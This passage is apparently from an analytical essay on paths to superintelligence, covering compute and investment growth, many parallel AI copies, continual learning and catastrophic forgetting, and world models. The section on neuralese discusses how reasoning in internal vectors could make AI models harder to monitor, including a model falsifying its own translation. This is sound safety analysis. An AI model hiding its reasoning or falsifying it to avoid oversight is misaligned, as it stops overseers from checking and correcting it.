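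This concession weakens the case less than it seems to, because training can supply the cleverness. AlphaGo's network learned which moves were worth examining, so the program could skip most of them. Practical problems are also often much easier than the worst case, and a good approximate answer will usually do. AI systems can also find better methods, which are new ideas that humans don't have to supply. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that found faster ways to multiply matrices, and others that produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that no algorithm can solve a standard problem of this kind in less than exponential time.

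### Five years of tenfold growth

At Genewein and colleagues' rate of tenfold growth a year (a factor of 1.5 from hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from algorithms), effective compute would grow 100,000-fold in five years. A developer could use all of it for one training run, run 100,000 times as many instances of a model as it does today, or split the compute between the two. Using it all for training would cut the loss by 44% under the simple formula above.

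Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 mostly support the estimate. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023, almost exactly the assumed 1.5. Investment is harder to check, because Epoch AI's own figure of 2.5 is the annual growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which already includes better hardware. Dividing it by 1.49 leaves growth in spending of only about 1.7 times a year. The largest training runs have grown faster, with their cost rising 3.5 times a year and their computation 5 times a year since 2020. The tenfold estimate therefore looks high for the world's total computing power and low for the largest training runs.

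| Assumption | Growth per year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Three factors, rounded down | 10 | 100,000 |
| Three factors, unrounded | 11.25 | 180,000 |
| Largest training runs (5 × 3) | 15 | 760,000 |
| All AI chips sold (2.5 × 3) | 7.5 | 24,000 |
| Investment stops growing (1.5 × 3) | 4.5 | 1,800 |
| Investment stops growing and algorithms slow down (1.5 × 1.9) | 2.85 | 190 |

If investment stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would take a little under eight years, instead of five, to grow 100,000-fold. This would delay progress without blocking it. Genewein and colleagues point out that even a fourfold yearly fall in cost would cut the price of a job from $1 billion today to about $250,000 in six years. A small laboratory could then afford the most expensive AI results of 2026, even if the best models got no better.

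But algorithms might not keep improving at the same rate once computing power grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments in which transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as older recurrent networks with 10^15 operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, so some of the progress that seems to come from new algorithms may come from using a few old ones at larger scale. When the researchers extrapolated to 10^23 operations, most of the total gain came from the transformer and Chinchilla's balance between network size and amount of training text. That is a long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 10^18.

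Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that if computation had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 8. That is a 1.9-fold gain each year, the figure in the table's last row. Even that gain comes almost entirely from the switch to the transformer. The last row is somewhat too pessimistic, because better chips would still allow larger runs on a fixed budget.

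If this account is right, it weakens the claim that no new idea is needed, because much of the factor of 3 would come from two past ideas whose benefits depend on growing budgets. The other likely explanation is better data, which is the sort of refinement the argument relies on. Epoch AI's article suggests that better data may account for most of the gains. Nobody knows how much each contributed, and the total is uncertain too. The article's best guess is that software, meaning algorithms and data together, improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Replacing the factor of 3 with that interval gives five-year growth of between 24,000-fold and 230 billion-fold.

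### Money, energy and text

The leading companies can't keep increasing their spending at the current rate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that its computing bill is growing fourfold a year. Five more years of that would bring the bill to about $41 trillion a year, more than the US economy produces. At 2.5 times a year it would be about $4 trillion, which is hard to imagine for a single company unless its systems were already doing a large share of the world's work. Defenders of the argument expect something like this, with revenue from each generation of systems paying for the next. Their reply is coherent, but it requires the systems to become very profitable before they are superintelligent.

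Energy sets a similar limit. The largest AI data centres draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. If power use grew as fast as investment, at 2.5 times a year, the largest site would need almost 100 gigawatts after five years, about a fifth of average US electricity consumption. Building also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of computing power adds a year between the decision to build and having working machines. Under that assumption, a cluster due around 2030 on the present trend would arrive around 2035. Training runs could grow faster than the stock for a year or two if developers gave them a larger share of it.

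The supply of text may be the first limit to matter. Hardware and investment together multiply raw computation by 3.75 each year, or by about 740 in five years. The Chinchilla result implies that the amount of text should grow roughly with the square root of training computation, so a training run with 740 times the computation would need about 27 times as much text. Chan and colleagues expect internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028.

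Developers have already begun to replace human text, mainly by training models on problems that the models generate and a program can check. They can also use extra computation to improve a model's answers and then train its successor on them. Filtering matters because naive training on a model's own output makes models worse. Another technique, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation. Distillation reproduces existing abilities with less computation, but the most capable model has no better model to learn from.

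None of these limits looks likely to stop progress within a year or two. Together they make it doubtful that the tenfold rate will last a decade, so the argument is strongest if AGI is close.

### A million copies

Copying changes the argument because developers could run the copies on computers they will already have. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. These companies now employ thousands. The number of copies would also grow quickly as prices fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. An early AGI might be far more expensive to run than today's models, in which case its owner would start with fewer copies.

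Copies of an AI have advantages that no human organisation has. They can start with the same knowledge, share what they learn directly and stop working without loss when nobody needs them. Genewein and colleagues note that an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would remove the need for many layers of management.

A million copies of an AI that is a competent researcher may not be able to do what one much better researcher can. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a proof. If the chances are independent, a million copies will almost certainly find it, and a proof checker can identify a correct attempt. But if they all fail for the same reason, such as lacking a necessary concept, more attempts won't help. And when answers can't be checked easily, somebody has to recognise the one good answer among a million, which may require the same ability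 the copies lack.

Some work also has to be done in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again. If a tenth of a ten-year project has to be done one step after another, the project takes at least a year however many AI copies join. Faster copies would shorten the thinking in those steps, but not the experiments. Trammell adds that identical copies share their biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

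Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much agents duplicate one another. They count the number of independent agents to which a team of N is equivalent:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how strongly the agents' answers agree, from 0 for complete independence to 1 for full consensus. The researchers had teams of up to 30 copies of a small model answer questions, read one another's answers and revise. On hard arithmetic problems, they estimated ρ at about 0.57 regardless of team size. At that value, thirty agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a million would be equivalent to 1.75. When agents reconsidered only their own answers, the answers stayed more varied, and thirty agents were equivalent to about six independent ones. Mixing different families of models was the only change that raised the ceiling.

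These results count against debate among copies more than against collectives in general. The models were small, and every agent worked on the same question, but an organisation divides a problem up. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested division of labour in 260 configurations of agents, models and tasks. On financial analysis, which can be split into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in a game, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. However, teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had less to work with, whereas the owner of a million copies would add computing power with each copy.

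Even with more computing power, a larger team of agents isn't always better. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared teams of one to seven agents and found that an intermediate size performed best. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, 2026) found that the best number of identical agents depends on the task, and attributed the drop in performance above that number mainly to coordination overhead.

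*Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports a more favourable estimate by Ord for larger swarms, in which ten times as many agents achieve as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens. If this held for six tenfold steps, a million agents would match one agent with between 700 and 16,000 times its usual tokens. That wastes most of the computation but saves time. For example, a team of four needed about twice the tokens of one agent and could finish in half the time.

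In September 2026, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on a long-standing mathematics problem, and they solved it (Davenport, 2026, *It's the Agents, Stupid!*). Organising teams this large may be easier than many people expected. Mollick had predicted that humans would need to design the structure of agent teams much as they design companies, but now says in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that agents have learned to do it themselves. Mathematics suits large teams unusually well, though, since thousands of agents can try different approaches and a program can check the result. Superintelligence would require similar success in nearly every domain, including those where checking is slow or a matter of judgement.

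The evidence so far suggests that a collective of AI copies could be superhuman at tasks that are easy to divide and check well before it was superhuman at everything else. Variety among the copies would help with the other tasks. Trammell expects AI teams to become more diverse than human ones eventually, because developers can train each copy differently and let it keep learning from its own work. Deployed models still can't keep learning in this way.

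## Learning after deployment, lasting memory and reasoning outside text

A new employee is often of little use in the first month and very useful after a year. Much of the difference comes from small lessons about the job, such as which client hates phone calls or why a colleague wrote an odd piece of code. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so it can improve at the job only if it is given such lessons again as text.

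In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave two examples of models losing what they had learned while working with him, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. When Patel shows a model how he would rewrite its paragraphs, it begins to make good suggestions for the next one, but it loses this feel for his style when the session ends. The coding agent Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation it had worked out with him, because its summary of the earlier conversation left out the reason for the optimisation.

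### Weights, context and notes

Information about a job can be in a model's weights, its limited context window, or notes that other software stores.

| | Weights | Context window | External notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How information gets in | Training | A user or program adds text | The agent or its software writes a file |
| How the model uses it | Directly, in every answer | By reading it along with the task | Only after software copies it into the context |
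| How it gets lost | Later training overwrites it | The session ends or the window fills up | The note omits it, or nobody retrieves the note |
| Main difficulty | Learning without forgetting | The cost of long contexts | Knowing what to write down |

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, puts all three into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the agent's software retains outside them, e is new experience, and U is the procedure that learns from e. In most current agents, only s changes. The model reads the relevant parts of s in its context.

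Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that context length, lasting memory and task length are independent of one another. The first two are easy to confuse, but a model that can read a very long text at once may still start every session with no memory of its user. An agent with a short context can get through a long task by summarising as it goes, at the risk of dropping something important.

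Keeping everything in the context would avoid the summaries, but in a standard transformer every token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the context's length. According to TBPN Digest's *Why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025), Patel thought it implausible that contexts could grow from 2 million tokens to 1 billion without a new architecture. The longer context would be 500 times the length and need 250,000 times the computation for attention. Some forms of attention need less computation, but they generally lose some precision about distant text.

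Notes are easy to keep, but some skills are hard to write down. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in June 2025, Patel imagines teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then having them write advice for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No amount of advice would be enough. The analogy is somewhat unfair to language models, because they have had far more practice relevant to most office jobs than a beginner has had with a saxophone.

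### Catastrophic forgetting

An alternative is to keep training the model on its own experience, but training a neural network on new material can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers had found this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, by 1989. A model with two weights is enough to show how it happens.

Suppose the model predicts a courier's surcharge in dollars. It adds one weight if a parcel is heavy and another if it is fragile, and both weights start at 0. In the first task, every parcel is both heavy and fragile, with a $2 surcharge, so training raises both weights equally, to 1 each. In the second task, every parcel is heavy but not fragile, and there is no surcharge. The model predicts $1, so training lowers the weight for "heavy" to 0. It now gets the second task right, but its prediction for heavy, fragile parcels has fallen from $2 to $1.

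A weight of 0 for "heavy" and 2 for "fragile" would suit both tasks. The model can approach these weights by alternating between the tasks, but not by training only on the second, which has no fragile parcels and so never raises the "fragile" weight. Returning to the first task moves the weights to 0.5 and 1.5, and the second task then moves them to 0 and 1.5. More rounds bring them arbitrarily close to 0 and 2.

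The brain may use a similar method. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then replays them to the neocortex. The neocortex changes only a little with each replay, so new memories mix with old ones instead of replacing them. A modelling study covered in The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) suggests that the brain may also protect old memories by inhibiting particular dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals, so that overlapping groups of cells can form new memories without erasing existing ones.

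AI developers can also mix old data into each new round of training. This works fairly well, but they have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again, so it is a poor way for a model to learn from a single correction.

### Learning without forgetting

Another idea is to protect the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. DeepMind researchers introduced a method of this kind, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. They train a network on task A and save its weights, θ_A. Then they estimate the importance Fᵢ of each weight, which is roughly how strongly the network's predictions on task A respond to a small change in that weight. When they train on task B, they minimise

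L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on the new task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The second term acts like springs that pull each weight back towards its old value, with the stiffest springs on the most important weights.

In the courier example, both weights are equally important to the first task. With squared error as the loss, an importance of 1 for each weight and λ = 2, the weight for "heavy" settles at 0.5. The model is then wrong by 50 cents on both tasks, so the penalty has only split the error between them. The penalty works much better when the model has spare weights. Suppose the parcels in the second task are also oversized, which no parcel in the first task was. The weight for "oversized" has no importance for the first task, so it can fall to −1 without penalty, and the model gets both tasks right. A large network starts with many spare weights,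 but presumably has fewer after each task.

Networks that learn one task after another also tend to lose their ability to learn anything new, partly because many of their units stop being useful. *Continual backpropagation*, a method that Sutton and several colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, addresses this problem. To study this loss, they trained networks to tell two kinds of image apart, then two others, and so on. In an earlier report on this work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th.

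Their method adds a step to ordinary training. The program keeps a running score of how useful each unit is, based on how active it is and how strongly later units depend on it. Every so often, the program resets a tiny share of the lowest-scoring units. A reset unit gets random incoming weights, so that it may learn something new, and outgoing weights of zero, so that it doesn't disturb the network's answers at first. The program then exempts the unit from resets for a while, to give it time to become useful.

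Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed. His claim goes further than the 2024 experiments, which mainly showed that a network can keep its ability to learn. Resetting idle units would not help the courier model, because both of its weights are in use.

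Developers can also let a model update its weights while it works. In test-time training, the software trains the model to predict the next word of the text it is reading, as in pretraining, and adjusts some of the weights after each passage. If the software discards these adjustments at the end of the document, they serve as a more compact context, not a lasting memory.

If it keeps them, forgetting becomes a risk again. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a language model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score dropped by 89% when training could change all the weights, and by 71% when training changed only a small add-on to the network. When training changed only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts, the score dropped by 11% and the model learned the facts equally well. This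 is probably the most encouraging of these results, although it concerns isolated facts, and a job mostly requires skills and judgement.

### How well agents learn on the job

Most tests of AI agents treat each task separately, so they can't show whether experience helps. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six series of related tasks. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with at most 15 exploratory queries for each. The agent can discover the database's quirks only by using it. For instance, electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

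They ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question, and computed

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 of a possible 60 points. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context, had a gain of 25.4%. When the same model kept a notepad instead, its gain was 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate memory system running on GPT-5.4, had a gain of 8.6% and cost twice as much per run as the best system.

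Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. This seems a little too general, because GPT-5.4 scored about the same with a memory system called Mem0 (20.2%) as with its full history (20.1%). Differences between subjects were much larger. Claude Code gained 65.1% at predicting sales, while the top-ranked system learned almost nothing from experience with poker, a codebase or epidemiological studies. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback that their answers were wrong. None of the systems changed its weights, so the results are little evidence of what weight updates could add. Developers have also released stronger models since the study.

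*Continual Learning Exam* covers more kinds of work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task has five assignments in the same role, and an agent must pass one to unlock the next. The agents keep their notes and files between assignments, but their weights stay fixed. With one chance to revise after feedback, the best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. The feedback and second attempt raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 configurations.

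The benchmark's designers take this as a sign of how hard sustained learning is for current systems. But the ladder format makes the scores look worse than the agents' work on any one assignment. A system with a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would finish about 24% of the ladders and pass about 46% of all assignments, close to the actual results. So the headline scores don't show whether an agent fails to learn or is simply wrong a quarter of the time. The comparison with a fresh start in *Continual Learning Bench* is more informative.

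### How much data learning takes

Data efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example, is a separate ability from lasting memory. An agent could remember every lesson and still need a thousand corrections to learn what an employee learns from one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", a difference he thinks is fundamental.

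People usually estimate the gap by comparing word counts. A child hears very roughly 5 million words a year, or 100 million by age 20. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. By this measure, the model needed about 110,000 times as much language as a person.

People dispute almost every part of this comparison. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that it leaves out the senses. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and on his estimate the eyes deliver about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to around 115 trillion bytes. Llama 3's training text is about 30 trillion bytes at two bytes per token, so by this measure the child has received nearly four times as much data. However, people blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so sight probably doesn't explain much of the gap in language.

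A model also learns much more than any one person, including dozens of languages and much of law and chemistry. Nobody knows how much text it would need to learn only what a typical 20-year-old knows. The comparison is also difficult because a child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, which is too little to store many facts but possibly enough to specify a very good learning procedure.

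Poor-quality text may also explain some of the gap. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that compared training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better architectures did, mostly because developers had learned to filter text and to generate useful synthetic text. If so, some of those 15 trillion tokens taught the model very little, and counting them all makes it seem worse at learning from good examples than it is.

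Giving people and models a task that is new to both is probably fairer. Patel suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and considers this speed of learning one of the main remaining differences between people and AI. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, is close to such a test. Raschka reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the software around the model makes a big difference. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, scored the later GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and at 70.3% with the standard one, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

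These scores strongly suggest that models can learn new rules from a little experience. But they learn in context, so what they learn doesn't last by itself. Commercial video games are also much longer and messier than puzzles, so Patel could still be right about games in general.

### Reasoning and memory in vectors

A reasoning model's chain of thought is also a kind of note-taking. *AI 2027* compares the model to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing thoughts down. Its proposed remedy, called "neuralese", is to let the model pass its internal vectors forward instead of words.

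A transformer processes each token through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector that represents the results computed so far. At each layer, a token can draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, but only from lower layers. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token and reads it in again. Reasoning with more consecutive steps than the network has layers therefore has to go through tokens.

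A token carries far less information than the model's internal vector can hold. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits, about as much as one number stored at the usual 16-bit precision. The internal vector has thousands of such numbers, and 5,000 of them can hold at most 80,000 bits, as much as 4,800 tokens. A network might use only a fraction of that capacity. Still, a model that writes "so the second approach fails" leaves out nearly everything it had computed about why.

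Kokotajlo and colleagues extend the idea to long-term memory. In their scenario, a model keeps banks of vectors instead of text files, and all the agents that work for one person, company or profession can share a bank. The model could then store lessons that are hard to put into words, and its weights wouldn't have to change. Research hasn't got that far. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods for reasoning in vectors work only within a single piece of text and keep nothing between interactions.

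The main drawback of neuralese is slower training. When a transformer trains on the sentence "This is an example", it can predict every word at once, because the training text already contains the words that precede each one. With neuralese, the network needs the vector from "This" before it can process "is", and the vector from "is" before it can process "an". Processing one token at a time leaves most of a chip's capacity idle. The slowdown matters less in reinforcement learning, where the model already writes its attempts one token at a time. Reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training, so neuralese should be more attractive now than when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025.

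No leading company is known to use full neuralese, but OpenAI may have taken a step towards it. *The Information* reported that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes each token and so can do more reasoning between tokens (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). It doesn't pass its final vector on to the next token, so it can still train on all the words of a text in parallel. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, the model still has to write down much of its reasoning, though its computation could be up to twice as deep as GPT-4's.

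Researchers worry about this because chains of thought are unusually easy to check. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, calls this an accidental safety benefit, since people, or weaker models they trust more, can read the intermediate steps. Hashim notes that OpenAI has caught misbehaviour in training this way. The text is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning, but it is in a language the reader knows. To read vectors, researchers would have to ask the model to translate them, which it could get wrong or falsify, or rely on tools that so far recover only part of what a network represents. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said of the Astra report that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

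A model can also do more without visible reasoning just by getting better at predicting text. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an estimate that an internal OpenAI model can, without writing down any reasoning, do tasks that take people 25 minutes (range 15 to 50). This estimate is second-hand, but it suggests that reasoning could gradually become harder to monitor without anyone deciding to adopt neuralese.

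### Is continual learning the missing breakthrough?

Sutton and Javed think learning after deployment is essential. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and that nobody used to need the term "continual learning" because "all learning is continual". Their main argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation and needs constant correction. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason.

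The argument is convincing about the need for updates, but it doesn't establish that the updates have to be in the weights. An agent that looks things up and keeps good notes also corrects its picture of the world. Sutton and Javed's dismissal of synthetic data fits poorly with AI's recent results in mathematics, where training on machine-generated problems appears to have helped a great deal. But mathematics is a narrow domain with fixed rules, so they could accept those results and still expect trouble elsewhere. They haven't yet shown that their alternative works at scale. They aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Constantin (2026) also reports the 20-watt figure in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

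In 2025 Patel also thought continual learning was the main bottleneck. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him as calling its absence a "huge huge problem", and he didn't expect a solution within the next few years. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He found it odd to be enthusiastic about this and also expect AGI soon, because a system that learned like a person could pick up such skills at work.

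Patel also argued that a solution would produce superintelligence even without further progress in algorithms. Copies of one model could work as accountants, programmers and researchers at the same time, and the model could combine what they all learned, which no human can do.

In November 2026, Patel (2026) shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* and now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put it at least the better part of a decade away. His reply to critics still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, so the shorter forecast is not a sign that continual learning has arrived. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He now expects AI systems that are good at AI research, where results are comparatively easy to check, to find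 the missing learning methods themselves fairly quickly.

Others never thought learning after deployment needed a special solution. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Mowshowitz suggested that Patel could start every session with a curated set of edited paragraphs in the model's context. A law firm could go further by fine-tuning a model on its own files. Developers can also retrain the main model every few months on what it did in deployment, which would spread each lesson to every copy. The model would learn more slowly than an employee does, and many clients would refuse to let their data be used to train a model that their competitors use.

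Mowshowitz is probably right about well-defined needs like Patel's writing style. The benchmarks support the general claim, that context and notes are enough, less well. If it were true, agents with their full history available should have gained much more from it than a quarter of what was possible. Lambert could reply that those models were too weak and that the gains will rise with each generation.

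A six-month experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give copies of one model the same job as a group of new employees. Some copies would start fresh every day, some would keep notes and records, and some would also update their weights. If the note-keeping copies kept improving for as long as the employees did, Lambert and Mowshowitz would be right. If they levelled off after a few weeks while the weight-updating copies kept improving and retained their old skills, the result would favour Sutton and Javed. If both groups levelled off early, poor data efficiency would be a more likely cause than limited memory.

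Existing tests are too short for this. *Continual Learning Bench* uses series of a few dozen problems, and *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares agents that work through 100 related tasks in sequence with agents that do each one independently. For Patel's new forecast, the most relevant job is AI research. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) sets up a series of machine-learning projects to measure whether what an agent learns on earlier projects affects how it explores later ones and how well it performs on them. Patel's forecast could still be right if agents did poorly on this test, provided that agents that start every project from scratch can discover how to retain what they learn.

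## Models of the world, perception and reliable planning

A *world model* is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including after its own actions. An agent needs one to predict the results of doing something new, which it could be bad at even if it remembered everything it had ever done. LeCun has argued for years that training on text can't produce a world model good enough for planning. He has left Meta and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build an alternative.

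### Why text might not be enough

The physical world is continuous and extremely detailed, while text is a sequence of tokens. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that LeCun concludes from this difference that systems built on text lack a grounded understanding of the world. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people rarely write down exact speeds, distances or forces, and many different situations fit the same description. A sentence about a glass that fell and broke doesn't give the height of the table or the hardness of the floor. More text of the same kind may never supply these details.

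Text also mostly records what other people did, but to plan, a system has to predict what its own actions would cause. Rain and open umbrellas go together in stories, and a system that learned only this association might predict that opening an umbrella would make it rain. This objection is weaker now than in 2022, when LeCun set out his alternative, because reinforcement learning lets a model act, for example by running code, and learn from the result.

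Another worry is that errors add up. If an agent gets each step of a plan right 98% of the time and can't undo mistakes, it has a 36% chance of getting through 50 steps. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the chance rises to 90%. The worry is therefore strongest for tasks where mistakes are irreversible or hard to notice.

### Predicting and planning in an abstract representation

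LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In simplified form, each training step works like this:

1. An encoder E converts an observation xₜ, such as a frame of video, into a vector E(xₜ).
2. A predictor P takes this vector and an action aₜ, and predicts the vector for the next observation.
3. The encoder converts the actual next observation into a vector, and the training program adjusts the weights to bring the prediction closer to it.

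The loss is the squared distance between the two:

L = ‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖²

A system that predicts every pixel of a street scene has to predict the movement of leaves, which is unpredictable and rarely matters. If the system instead predicts vectors produced by an encoder, the encoder can omit such details. But if the encoder gave every observation the same vector, the prediction loss would be zero and the system would have learned nothing. Developers prevent this with extra rules, such as a penalty when the vectors become too similar.

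To plan, the system encodes its current view and a view of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. It runs many sequences of actions through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted end is closest to the goal. Then it carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the process. Mistakes in the simulated attempts do no physical damage. The system can also pursue a new goal without relearning how the world works, an advantage that *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) stresses.

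As in other search problems, a system using this method can't try every possible plan, so it has to guess which few are worth trying. Errors also build up over a long imagined sequence, which Zidan and colleagues list among the field's persistent challenges. Observing the world again after each action limits this buildup, but an agent built on a language model can do that too.

The approach has had successes. DeepMind's MuZero reached a superhuman level at several games without knowing the rules in advance, by learning to predict only what mattered for planning. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learned mainly from video, can plan simple robot movements. But no system of this kind can do nearly as wide a range of tasks as a language model.

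### Do language models have a world model?

People who say that language models don't understand the world can mean several things. They might mean that the models have no usable world model, in which case developers may need an architecture like JEPA. They might mean that the models have one but use it unreliably, in which case better checking could be enough. Or they might mean that the models lack only physical experience, which robots or more video could provide.

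Researchers have found representations of objects and their relative positions inside language models. Alaswad and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that next-word prediction does not force such representations to stay consistent as a situation changes. They illustrated the problem with FLUX, a game they invented so that no model could have seen it before.

Two players, the Shrinker and the Amplifier, take turns on a row of five numbers, which starts as 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. A move either doubles a number or halves it, rounding down, and a number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one number is left, and the Amplifier wins if the sum goes above 20. If nobody has won after 15 moves, the Shrinker wins with fewer than three numbers left, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

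A language model turned these written rules into a simulator, and a learning program practised in it for 30,000 games. The trained program won 79% of its games against three language models, which won 11%. Alaswad and colleagues attribute the remaining 10% to invalid moves, such as choosing a number that had already disappeared.

The contest was unfair because the program had far more practice than the language models, which had none. The language models saw the whole board every turn, so the program had no extra information. They were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024 or January 2025. Alaswad and colleagues call the experiment an illustrative case study and do not claim that it shows an inherent limit of language models.

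The study's other match-ups are more informative. Playing as Amplifier, the language models won 10% to 16% of their games against the trained program, while a player that moved at random won 10.5%. So the language models were bad at FLUX. But a simple hand-written rule that considered only the next move beat the same opponent in all 1,000 games. Playing that role well evidently didn't require long-range planning, so the models' failure is weak evidence that they couldn't plan. And if a language model can write the simulator, a newer one could presumably write its own and use it during the game.

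### What ARC-AGI-3 asks, and what the adapted setup changes

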